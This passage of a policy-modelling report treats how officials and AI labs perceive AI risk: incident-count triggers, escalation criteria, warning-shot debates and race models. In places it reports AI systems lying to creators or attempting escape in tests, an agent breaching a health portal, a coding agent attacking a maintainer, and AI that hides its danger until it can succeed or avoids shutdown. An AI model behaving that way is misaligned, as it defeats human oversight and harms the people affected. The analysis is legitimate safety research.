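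In the Kalman filter, K follows from the two variances, but nobody knows what variances officials have in mind. Economists had the same problem with inflation expectations and found a way to estimate K from forecasts. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare how much forecasters revise their predictions with the errors in the revised predictions. If forecasters revise too little, outcomes tend to exceed the forecasts they revised upward.

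The method follows from the updating equation. Suppose many forecasters each see the actual value x with their own independent noise. When the economist averages their forecasts, the noise cancels out. If F(t) is the average forecast, then

F(t) − F(t − 1) = K × [x(t) − F(t − 1)].

The left side is the average revision. The remaining error is

x(t) − F(t) = (1 − K) × [x(t) − F(t − 1)].

Dividing the error by the revision gives (1 − K)/K. The economist therefore regresses the average forecast error on the average revision and reads the gain off the coefficient β:

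K = 1 / (1 + β).

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that when professional forecasters raise their average forecast of US inflation by one percentage point, inflation on average turns out about another 1.2 points higher than the new forecast (β ≈ 1.2). This implies a Kalman gain K of 1/2.2, or about 0.45 a quarter, so forecasters give new information slightly less than half the weight. β also equals (1 − K)/K, which is the Kalman filter's lag in periods. If officials perceived a steadily growing AI hazard with this gain, they would trail it by about 1.2 quarters, or 3.6 months.

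The same coefficient could also come from a sticky-information model, in which each forecaster ignores the news most of the time and then catches up completely. A β of 1.2 would then mean that about 55 percent of forecasters do not update in a given quarter. The average forecast looks the same as with noisy information, but the remedies differ. Clearer evidence would speed up people who doubt what they read, while people who are not paying attention need someone to bring the evidence to them.

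Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, finds that individuals stay too close to their own previous forecasts in surveys covering inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth. In contrast to Coibion and Gorodnichenko, he rejects both the noisy-information and the sticky-information model for individuals. If he is right, K partly measures habit rather than a sensible response to noise, and improving the evidence might not raise it much.

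Stated forecasts may also differ from beliefs. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turen, 2024) shows that professional inflation forecasts often stay fixed for a while and then change by a large amount. A forecaster whose belief moves a little every month may not publish a revision until the accumulated change is worth announcing. The measured gain is then zero in most months and very large in a few, which misrepresents how the belief changed. Officials' public statements on AI are probably even lumpier, since a government may publish its assessment once a year and need several ministries to agree on it. In such data, a low gain is difficult to distinguish from a high threshold for announcing changes.

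### Could AI forecasts provide the data?

To run this regression for AI risk, a researcher needs people who repeatedly forecast the same quantity, and an outcome to compare the forecasts with. Existing expert surveys lack one or both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their questions only once, so there are no revisions. The experts in the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues could revise their answers, but the survey lasted only a few months, so hardly any of the revisions could reflect new events. The forecast errors will not be known until about 2030. Even then, each risk will have only one outcome to compare with the probabilities the experts gave.

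Metaculus, a website where users post forecasts and update them whenever they like, has much longer series. But most of its prominent long-range questions on AI have not resolved, so a modeler can see how the forecasts changed but can't yet measure their errors. Many are also about when AI will reach a certain capability rather than how dangerous it will be. A forecaster may come to expect advanced AI sooner while becoming more confident that it will be safe. The gain for timelines could help a modeler estimate how quickly people notice faster progress, but it is not the gain for perceived risk.

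Researchers can estimate the gain K from questions that have not resolved by measuring how much of each average revision repeats in the next. Under the same assumptions as before, each average revision equals 1 − K times the previous one plus an unpredictable part. With a gain of 0.39, about 61 percent of a revision repeats in the next quarter.

The series for AI are too short to estimate the gain precisely. Five years of quarterly data give about 20 revisions. If the true gain is 0.39, the 95 percent interval for the estimate runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.74, which corresponds to a lag of anywhere from one month to more than five years. Adding more questions helps less than it seems to, because one impressive new model can change the answers to all of them at once.

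The average on a forecasting site can also move slowly for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs. Some users do not return to update old forecasts, and newcomers may hold different views from those who leave. Forecast dates for an event that has not happened also have to move later as time passes, because the event can no longer happen on a date that has passed. All of these can make the revisions look like the result of a low or high gain.

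More fundamentally, the method requires the noise to differ from person to person. Inflation forecasters may weigh different data and models, but people who follow AI mostly read about the same incidents and test results. If a test result misleads everyone, averaging their forecasts does not remove the error. In the extreme case where all forecasters see the same evidence and use it correctly, their revisions do not predict their errors, so β is zero and the formula gives a gain of 1, even if the evidence is so noisy that the actual gain is 0.18. For AI, this bias would make perception look faster than it is.

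Researchers could collect better data by asking a fixed panel of officials every quarter how many incidents of a given type a public register will list for particular future quarters. These questions would resolve within months, and the officials would forecast each quarter's count several times before it was known. Asking what evidence each official had seen would help separate private noise from shared noise. The panel would still measure beliefs about ordinary incidents rather than catastrophe, and changes in reporting would affect the counts. But it would study the people whose perception the forecasts make assumptions about, whereas users of a forecasting site may revise their views much faster than a ministry does.

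## Action triggered by observed incidents

Governments and companies can decide in advance to become more careful once incidents reach a certain number or severity, without having to estimate the hazard. Such a rule is easier to write into law than a threshold on perceived risk, because officials who disagree about the hazard can still agree on how many incidents have happened.

The simplest rule triggers action after one incident above a set severity. Other rules trigger it after a set number of smaller incidents, often within a period such as a year, or when the total losses from all incidents reach a limit. Under any of these rules, a catastrophe could happen before the threshold is reached.

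### The wait for n incidents

Suppose incidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ a month, and let p again be the detection probability. Observed incidents then arrive at a rate of pλ a month, with an average gap of 1/(pλ) months between them. A threshold of n observed incidents takes n such gaps, so the mean wait is

n / (pλ).

If 0.5 incidents occur a month and officials act after observing three, officials who learn of 30 percent of incidents observe 0.15 a month and take 20 months on average to act. They would take six months on average if they learned of every incident.

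The wait also varies a lot by chance. It follows a gamma distribution with a standard deviation of √n / (pλ), which is 11.5 months for the officials who see 30 percent. Their wait is between 5 and 42 months in nine cases out of ten, so even a modeler who knew both rates exactly could not predict the year in which they would act.

### The race between warning and catastrophe

Now add a constant catastrophe hazard of h a month that does not depend on the incidents. The next event that matters is either an observed incident or the catastrophe. Their rates are pλ and h, so the probability that the incident comes first is pλ / (pλ + h). Because the rates are constant, this probability is the same after every incident. The incident has to come first n times in a row, so officials reach their threshold before the catastrophe with probability

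(pλ / (pλ + h))ⁿ.

When the hazard of catastrophe is 1 percent a month, which the running example reaches after about 40 months, officials who see 30 percent of incidents have a probability of 0.15 / 0.16 = 0.9375 of seeing another incident before a catastrophe. Their probability of seeing three incidents first is 82 percent, compared with 94 percent for officials who see every incident. Catastrophe therefore comes first about 18 percent of the time with partial observation and 6 percent with full observation.

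| Threshold | Mean wait, 30% observed | Threshold comes first, 30% observed | Mean wait, all observed | Threshold comes first, all observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident | 6.7 months | 94% | 2 months | 98% |
| 2 incidents | 13.3 months | 88% | 4 months | 96% |
| 3 incidents | 20 months | 82% | 6 months | 94% |
| 5 incidents | 33.3 months | 72% | 10 months | 91% |

Officials who see 30 percent of incidents and act on the first do about as well as officials who see everything and wait for three. A reporting delay makes less difference at this hazard. If every report took three months, the 82 percent would fall to 80.

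The same method works for the other rules. The next table assumes that officials learn of 30 percent of ordinary incidents but of every severe one, and that one incident in ten is severe. For the loss rule, it also assumes that observed losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10 million.

| Rule | Mean wait | Threshold comes first |
|---|---|---|
| One severe incident | 20 months | 83% |
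| Three observed incidents, however far apart | 20 months | 82% |
| Three observed incidents within 12 months | 28 months | 77% |
| Observed losses above $20 million in total | 20 months | 83% |

When reporting is poor, the 12-month window adds eight months of delay because old incidents often expire before the third is observed. If every incident were observed, the window would add little delay, since three incidents usually happen well within a year. Real losses vary far more than an exponential distribution allows, so a single large incident may determine when a loss rule takes effect.

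### When rates are not constant or independent

Incidents can have a shared cause. Suppose a flaw in one widely used model causes five incidents at once, and such clusters arrive every ten months on average. The long-run rate is still 0.5 incidents a month. Officials who observe every incident reach their threshold at the first cluster, but their mean wait rises from six months to ten, and the probability that the threshold comes first falls from 94 to 91 percent. The count is also weaker evidence, because five incidents with one cause provide little more information than one incident.

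Shared causes matter more when they affect what officials see. The detection probability of 30 percent might be the average of two equally likely cases. In the first, companies monitor their systems well and officials learn of 55 percent of incidents. In the second, companies monitor them badly and officials learn of 5 percent. The threshold comes first with a probability of 90 percent in the first case and 36 percent in the second. The average is 63 percent, well below the 82 percent that the formula gives for a detection probability of 30 percent.

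Rising rates need not change the chance that the threshold comes first. If incidents and the hazard both double every six months, their ratio stays the same, so the chance stays at 82 percent. The median wait for the threshold falls from 18 months to 10, but the hazard is higher during those months. The chance falls if the hazard grows faster than the incidents, which could happen if companies fixed the flaws that cause small accidents while their systems became more capable of causing large ones. If the hazard starts at 1 percent and doubles every six months while observed incidents stay at 0.15 a month, the threshold comes first only about half the time.

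The catastrophe may also come without any earlier incidents, if the system behaves well until it is able to succeed. If there is a 20 percent chance that the dangerous systems are of this kind, the probability that incidents reach the threshold before the catastrophe falls from 82 to 66 percent. Lowering the threshold or improving reporting cannot raise this probability above 80 percent, because in the other 20 percent of cases there are no incidents to count.

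### False alarms and missed alarms

So far a lower threshold has always looked better, because the race does not include the harm from acting when the risk is low. A false alarm occurs when incidents reach the threshold but the actual risk does not justify action. A missed alarm occurs when the actual risk justifies action but incidents stay below the threshold.

Suppose that high-risk years average six incidents and low-risk years average two, and that officials act if a year's count reaches the threshold.

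| Threshold | False alarm, 30% observed | Missed alarm, 30% observed | False alarm, all observed | Missed alarm, all observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 17% | 86% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 46% | 59% | 2% |
| 3 | 2% | 73% | 32% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 89% | 14% | 15% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 96% | 5% | 29% |

Within each pair of columns, lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones. Observing more incidents improves this tradeoff. At a false-alarm rate of about 12 percent, decision-makers miss nearly half of the high-risk years when 30 percent of incidents are observed, but only 15 percent of those years when all incidents are observed.

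Officials have to raise the threshold for action when reporting improves. If they set it at three observed incidents when they see 30 percent of incidents, and then start to see all of them, the chance of a false alarm in a low-risk year rises from 2 to 32 percent. So a new reporting law could set off an alarm even if the danger hasn't changed.

The best threshold also depends on how common high-risk years are and how bad each error is. If one year in ten is high-risk, the odds of high risk after n incidents, with full observation, are

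(1/9) × 3ⁿ × e⁻⁴.

The 3 is the ratio of the two incident rates, and the 4 is the difference between the two yearly averages. Officials should act when the odds that the year is high-risk exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed one. They should act at four incidents if a missed alarm is ten times as bad as a false one, and at two if it is 100 times as bad. Even with a threshold of four, about 60 percent of alarms would be false because low-risk years are so much more common. Officials who judge the rule by how many of its alarms are justified may abandon it even though it works as intended.

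### Escalation criteria tested on ten incidents

The calculations assume that everyone knows what counts as one incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. They designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. The criteria classify an incident as "escalate" if countries need to coordinate, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is necessary.

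| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this field, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together. |
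| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? |

Criterion 3 applies even if nobody has been hurt yet. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report any case of smallpox.

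| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Grok users create sexualized deepfakes | Escalate | Severity of the whole cluster |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | Severity of the whole cluster |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-made fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
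| Websites plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Agent platform Moltbook exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military AI selects targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
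| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a future school shooter | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

Gomez and colleagues then tested when a classification would change by varying details of the cases, such as how many countries an incident affected, whether the developer's data were available, and whether the victims were especially vulnerable. The paper does not report which variations changed which classifications, so a modeler cannot use it to rank the criteria by influence.

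The original Grok deepfake and psychological-harm cases escalated only because criterion 4 counted many small harms as one. Grok users produced about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, but no single image was severe enough to escalate. The psychological-harm case is based partly on OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

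The severity judgment behind these two results is open to doubt. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine them. An assessor who applied it literally might not have escalated either case.

The ten cases cannot be used to estimate the rates of false or missed alarms. Doing so would require an independent judgment of which incidents deserved escalation, as well as many ordinary incidents that the criteria could wrongly flag. The team that wrote the criteria also assessed the cases, most of which were already notorious. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might have decided differently.

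Their comparison with existing laws is more informative. California's SB 53 counts harm from "a single incident" and sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A breach that moderately harmed 10,000 people would fall below both. European financial regulation requires banks to combine related computer failures with the same root cause, and sets much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses.

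A fixed number of incidents is not a useful trigger for harms that occur continuously. With thousands of deepfakes an hour, the count would pass any reasonable threshold immediately and stay above it. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose acting on an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm, much as banks respond when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. They note that companies would first have to agree on categories of harm and then collect enough data to establish what is normal.

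A rule that compares incidents with a moving baseline can fail in the same way as a public that gets used to past incidents. If incidents double every six months, the current rate is about 1.85 times the average of the past 12 months, so the trend alone would never trigger a rule that requires twice that average. A fixed baseline avoids this, although someone has to justify keeping it as AI use grows.

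### The dispute over warning shots

Reaching a threshold helps only if people take the incidents as a warning and then do something useful. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that they often will. It argues that people and institutions tend not to act on a risk that brings short-term benefits and no immediate pain until one event makes the danger feel real. Its example is Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that shook American confidence in the country's technological lead. But American institutions responded to Sputnik by speeding up, and an AI incident that seemed to reveal a rival's lead could have the same effect.

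There is also reason to expect visible failures before a catastrophe, because AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others. A system might be capable enough to attempt something dangerous but too weak to finish it. Barnett's expectation that society will learn from failures in weaker systems depends on such cases.

*Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), a page in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the opposite view. It argues that the warnings have already come and were ambiguous. In 2010, people sometimes predicted that the world would take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, though only some of the time and in contrived situations, and the public has mostly been indifferent. The page adds that experts will never agree on what a single observation means, because developers have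 an incentive to play down such evidence. It also argues that by the time an attempt succeeds, earlier attempts will have made the behavior old news.

The page also predicts that people would draw the wrong lesson from a large disaster. It argues that a superintelligence would leave no chance to recover, so any disaster that people survive must come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, companies could argue that the real problem was misuse and that the world needed better AI to defend itself. The page compares this with the response to COVID-19, when governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident remained a possible cause.

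According to the page, if a disaster caused by a weak system did lead to a halt, this would probably be because people were already worried about superintelligence. In its analogy, officials who already wanted a war were ready to use the September 11 attacks as grounds for invading Iraq. On this view, calling an incident a warning requires some prior belief in the danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible can take the same incident as proof that AI companies have poor security.

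This last argument matters most to a modeler, because a rule that counts incidents was supposed to work without agreement about the risk. Officials can partly answer the objection by adopting the rule in advance, which settles what counts before anyone has a reason to explain an incident away. They still have to take the risk seriously enough to adopt the rule and keep it.

The evidence about how people respond to incidents is mixed. The muted response in 2025 came before the incidents of 2026, and after the Medicare breach Australia's prime minister at least ordered a review. The page mentions that every plane crash leads to an exhaustive investigation, and that NASA corrected its spacecraft after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. It explains that engineers understood those machines well enough to find the fault, whereas nobody can yet trace an AI's misbehavior to its cause in the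 same way. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will learn how to fix their systems, but a weaker reason to doubt that governments will restrict them, since officials can ground an aircraft model before they know why one crashed.

The two sides disagree about different parameters. If incidents are ambiguous, officials may treat only half of those they observe as warnings. In the earlier example, where officials observe 30 percent of incidents, this doubles the mean wait to 40 months and lowers the probability that the threshold comes first from 82 to 69 percent. If officials instead recognize every observed incident but choose an effective response only half the time, the probability that they reach the threshold first stays at 82 percent, but the probability that they both reach it first and respond effectively is only 41 percent.

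### Forecasts conditional on escalating disasters

In an eight-week project in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were skeptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it how AI disasters would change their view of the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The skeptics were nine superforecasters (generalists with outstanding forecasting records) and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community.

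The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over two months of discussion, the median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent among the concerned and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent among the skeptics.

One conditional question concerned "escalating warning shots" by 2030. AI would first have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage within three days. Within three years, a second event would have to kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $10 billion in damage. Participants answered once in about ten minutes and again after about an hour's work.

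| Group and version | Probability of escalating warning shots | Existential risk if they happen | Existential risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, ten minutes | 9% | 37% | 23.33% |
| Concerned, one hour | 5% | 17% | 23.38% |
| Skeptics, ten minutes | 0.20% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Skeptics, one hour | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% |

All figures are group medians. The researchers calculated the last column from each participant's other answers. The medians in one row can come from different people, so combining them may not give the group's overall forecast.

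The disasters raised the concerned group's median forecast of existential catastrophe in the quick version and lowered it in the longer version. A disaster would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it might also make governments act. With more time, the concerned participants may have given more weight to that possible response. But the longer version also included additional definitions, and the median of 11 people can move a long way when one or two change their minds. The reversal is too fragile to support a claim that warning shots would make the world safer.

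The answers also don't isolate the effect of a disaster on caution. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants forecast the risk in a world where the disasters had happened, with everything else that implies about the world. A participant could expect the disasters to prompt strict regulation and still give a higher risk, because AI would have turned out to be more dangerous than expected. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ask directly which measures governments would adopt after such events.

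In the longer version, the disasters raised the skeptics' median forecast 13-fold, but only to 1.3 percent. Whether they would then support action depends on how much risk they will tolerate, which may be less than their forecasts suggest. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Skeptics also forecast whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1 percent chance and said they would raise their forecast of existential catastrophe from 0.10 percent to 1 percent if it happened. A test result that harmed nobody would therefore move them almost as far as two disasters that could together kill 110,000 people.

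## How disclosure and deployment shape the evidence

OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the Medicare breach before it told anyone in Australia, so part of the delay was a choice. Companies decide what to disclose and how widely to deploy their systems, and both decisions change the evidence everyone else uses to judge the risk. The models so far leave out this effect because they treat the observation lag, noise and detection probability as fixed numbers.

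Let u be the amount of use that AI systems get in a month and k the number of incidents per unit of use. With detection probability p, the expected number of observed incidents is

p × k × u.

Suppose k doubles every six months as systems become more capable, and a worried company halves access to its best system every six months. The number of observed incidents then stays constant. If the hazard of catastrophe depends on what the system can do and hardly at all on how many people use it, the hazard keeps doubling while officials who count incidents see no change.

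Restricting a system's deployment also makes the remaining evidence noisier, because there are fewer incidents to count. When incidents are independent, the typical random error in a monthly count is the square root of its average. For an average of 25 incidents, the error is five, or 20 percent of the average. For an average of four, it is two, or 50 percent.

The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data can stop holding when a new policy changes people's incentives. For example, if a law punishes companies for the incidents they report, the detection probability p may fall just as officials start to rely on it.

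### Two laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* examines why a lab's warning may fail to persuade its rival. Two competing labs each have an early-warning system, and neither can see what the other's detects. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its rival.

The model's main result is a trap in which both labs set their thresholds for action too high because each fears losing its position in the race. Even a compelling warning then doesn't lead them to act together. In an invented example, a lab would undertake the safety project at a perceived risk of 20 percent if its rival did the same, but only at 60 percent if it had to act alone. If both labs perceive a risk of 40 percent, both would benefit from acting together, but neither will go first. Two labs already cooperating would continue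 to cooperate at 40 percent.

This dependence on the past, known as hysteresis, means that evidence strong enough to prevent a race may be too weak to stop one that has already started. It also makes a fixed threshold harder to use in a forecast, because the level of perceived risk at which a lab acts depends on what it expects its rival to do.

A lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the evidence it shares, so the rival may discount it. Suppose the lab's warning system raises an alarm in 80 percent of high-risk cases and 20 percent of low-risk ones. A rival that trusts the lab's announcement of an alarm raises its estimate of the chance of high risk from 10 to 31 percent, as with the four-to-one evidence in the earlier Bayesian example. If the rival suspects that the lab would announce an alarm half the time when there was none, it raises its estimate to only 14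 percent.

Now suppose the rival can check the evidence and would expose 90 percent of false alarms. An announcement that survives the check raises the rival's estimate to 27 percent, close to the value under full trust. This fits the model's finding that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. Selective disclosure that makes a warning look more severe can make it less convincing, because it undermines trust in shared evidence.

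However, to let a competitor verify a dangerous capability, a lab may have to reveal how it produced it. An outside evaluator whom both labs trust could reduce this problem. The model's author also assesses whether labs could manipulate current early-warning systems, and proposes a simplified method for scoring warnings. The method builds on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) that addresses the risk of an AI secretly pursuing its own aims.

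### How quickly labs can detect a rival's acceleration

Labs also need evidence about one another's progress. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximizing firms would restrain themselves without government intervention. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing together at exactly speed g.

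A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β. Future profits are discounted at rate r. In the version with a monitoring lag, a firm's new model stays hidden from its rival for a time L, until the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly accelerates from speed g to speed 1 can therefore build a lead of (1 − g) × L before its rival responds by racing too.

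Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of secretly racing, B(L), with the value of pacing forever, P. If the hazard is a constant h whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, the two values are

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg + h)s) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ from L to ∞ of exp(−(r − α + β + h)s) ds

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

In B(L), the first integral covers the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second covers the race after the rival notices. The factor in front of the second integral is the lasting benefit of the lead. The hazard h appears in both integrals because the firm that races also risks its own profits. Pacing is sustainable if B(L) is no larger than P.

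With illustrative annual rates of r = 0.15, α = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and safety advancing at half the maximum speed, pacing is worth 10 times the firm's initial annual profit. With a hazard of 10 percent a year, secret racing is worth 8.4 times that profit if the lag is one year and 10.4 times if it is two. The two strategies are worth the same when the lag is about 22 months.

| Annual hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing is sustainable |
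|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 6% | 5 months |
| 10% | 22 months |
| 15% | 44 months |
| 20% | 6 years |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

The lower limit of 5 percent is (1 − g)(α − β), and the upper limit of 30 percent is (1 − g)α. Below the lower limit, the risk is too small to outweigh the gains from racing, even if each firm sees everything the other does. Above the upper limit, secret racing is so dangerous to the firm doing it that the lag no longer matters.

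This model assumes that firms know the hazard. If they misjudge it, whether they hold back depends on the risk they perceive. Suppose a rival's work takes a year to become visible and the actual hazard is 10 percent. Firms that perceive the hazard correctly can sustain pacing, but firms that perceive only 6 percent cannot, because at 6 percent a lag of more than five months makes cheating worthwhile. Underestimating the danger and detecting rivals slowly therefore compound each other's effects.

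A short lag does not guarantee restraint, because with any positive lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium, in which neither gains by changing its behavior alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could reveal internal progress earlier, which would allow pacing under more conditions. Their model probably understates the value of this access because it counts danger only from deployed systems, while the agent that breached the Medicare portal was still in internal training and evaluation.

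Faster detection can also do harm before it helps. In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, firms that stop cannot restart. According to a passage quoted in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, better detection means a firm loses less by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped. If both firms wait, neither stops early. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes stable again. This happens at intermediate levels of trust, meaning the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

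Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each bears all the hazard its research adds, so all of them slow to the coordinated pace. In an illustrative calibration without immediate publication, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much research they do. Immediate publication would give the findings to people who might misuse them, so it is more useful as a benchmark in a model than as a policy.

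### Warnings that do not slow a race

A lab might believe a warning completely and still refuse to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of winning, I the investment needed to deploy, D the harm that a disaster does to each player, and π the probability that deployment is safe. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys expects

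πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player who waits expects −(1 − π)D, because a disaster would harm both of them equally.

Deploying is better than waiting whenever V exceeds I/π, a threshold that doesn't depend on the harm D because D cancels out. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which grows with D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a net loss.

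For example, let V be 20, I be 10, D be 100 and π be 80 percent. The player who deploys expects a loss of 14, and the player who waits expects a loss of 20. If a warning convinces both players that a disaster would be ten times as harmful, the expected losses become 194 and 200, so deploying is still better by 6.

| What the players believe | They deploy when V exceeds | Deployment is worthwhile when V exceeds |
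|---|---|---|
| Harm of 100, 80% chance of safety | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Harm of 1,000, 80% chance of safety | 12.5 | 262.5 |
| Harm of 100, 50% chance of safety | 20 | 120 |
| Harm of 100, 80% chance of safety for oneself but 75% for the rival | 6.25 | 37.5 |

Tan concludes that a warning shot would not by itself change the race. This follows if the warning only makes a disaster seem worse. If it also makes safe deployment seem less likely, the same formula gives a higher threshold for deployment. Lowering π, the perceived probability of safe deployment, from 80 to 50 percent raises the threshold from 12.5 to 20. If the value of winning doubled every year, this would delay deployment by only about eight months.

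A warning can even speed up the race when each player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In the last row of the table, the threshold is lower because the player also wants to prevent the rival's more dangerous deployment. If the harm then doubles to 200, the threshold falls from 6.25 to zero. But an incident in a player's own system might end its belief that its system is safer, which would remove this extra reason to hurry.

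The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that a player who waits is certain the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose there is instead a 10 percent chance that the rival also holds back, in which case nobody wins and nobody is harmed. The threshold for deployment is then 15 with a harm of 100 and 37.5 with a harm of 1,000, so a more alarming warning makes players more cautious. For the same reason, Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard favors restraint. In their model, a rival may respond to a pause by pausing too, and holding back the frontier reduces the danger for both firms.

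The disagreement is therefore about whether one lab's restraint can lower the risk. Tan argues that by the time labs are deciding whether to deploy, each can take its opponent's acceleration as given. Some evidence from September 2026 points the other way. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development that month, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support. But an executive can easily express support, and under either theory each lab would like its rivals to slow down.

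*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while the researchers varied the maximum risk. Falling behind drove participants to make unsafe choices, an effect that a forecast would miss if it modelled only perceived risk. However, the risk fell only on the participants who took it, so the experiment does not test what people do when a disaster would harm everyone.

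Tan does expect a warning to work if it leads governments to change what the players stand to gain or lose. In the first row of the table, a private penalty of 50 for an unsafe deployment would double the threshold from 12.5 to 25. Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize would have the same effect. A model therefore needs a separate variable for the risk that governments perceive, because a warning that doesn't change the labs' behavior may still push a government past its own threshold.

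Monitoring also helps in this model, but only for a time. While a rival is clearly far from deployment, a lab can keep testing. When monitoring reveals that the rival is about to win, the lab may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

### Learning by waiting and learning from use

Deployment also creates evidence. Society can wait for better evidence before using AI widely if it learns about AI's harms simply as time passes, but waiting produces no evidence if society learns only from use.

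In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns as time passes. Their economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a constant rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology, and each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none will come. When the disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology.

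Let μ be the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ its yearly rate of arrival if it is, and η the probability that a sector cannot switch back. It is best for a sector to adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being unable to switch back).

As μ falls, more sectors pass this test, starting with those where the technology could do the least damage, so adoption is gradual. Society has reason to wait because some sectors may be unable to switch back. If every sector could switch back immediately, η would be zero, and society should adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

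In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year. If the new one grows at 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. The formula implies that no sector should adopt it for the first 18 years and that only half should have adopted it after 35 years.

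If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth leads to slower adoption because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. A short delay also gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

This model assumes that society notices a disaster immediately. After 20 years with no observed disaster, the probability that one is coming falls from 20 to 8.4 percent. If officials had only a 50 percent chance of recognizing such harm when it happened, the probability would fall only to 14.6 percent. Poor detection therefore strengthens the case for gradual adoption.

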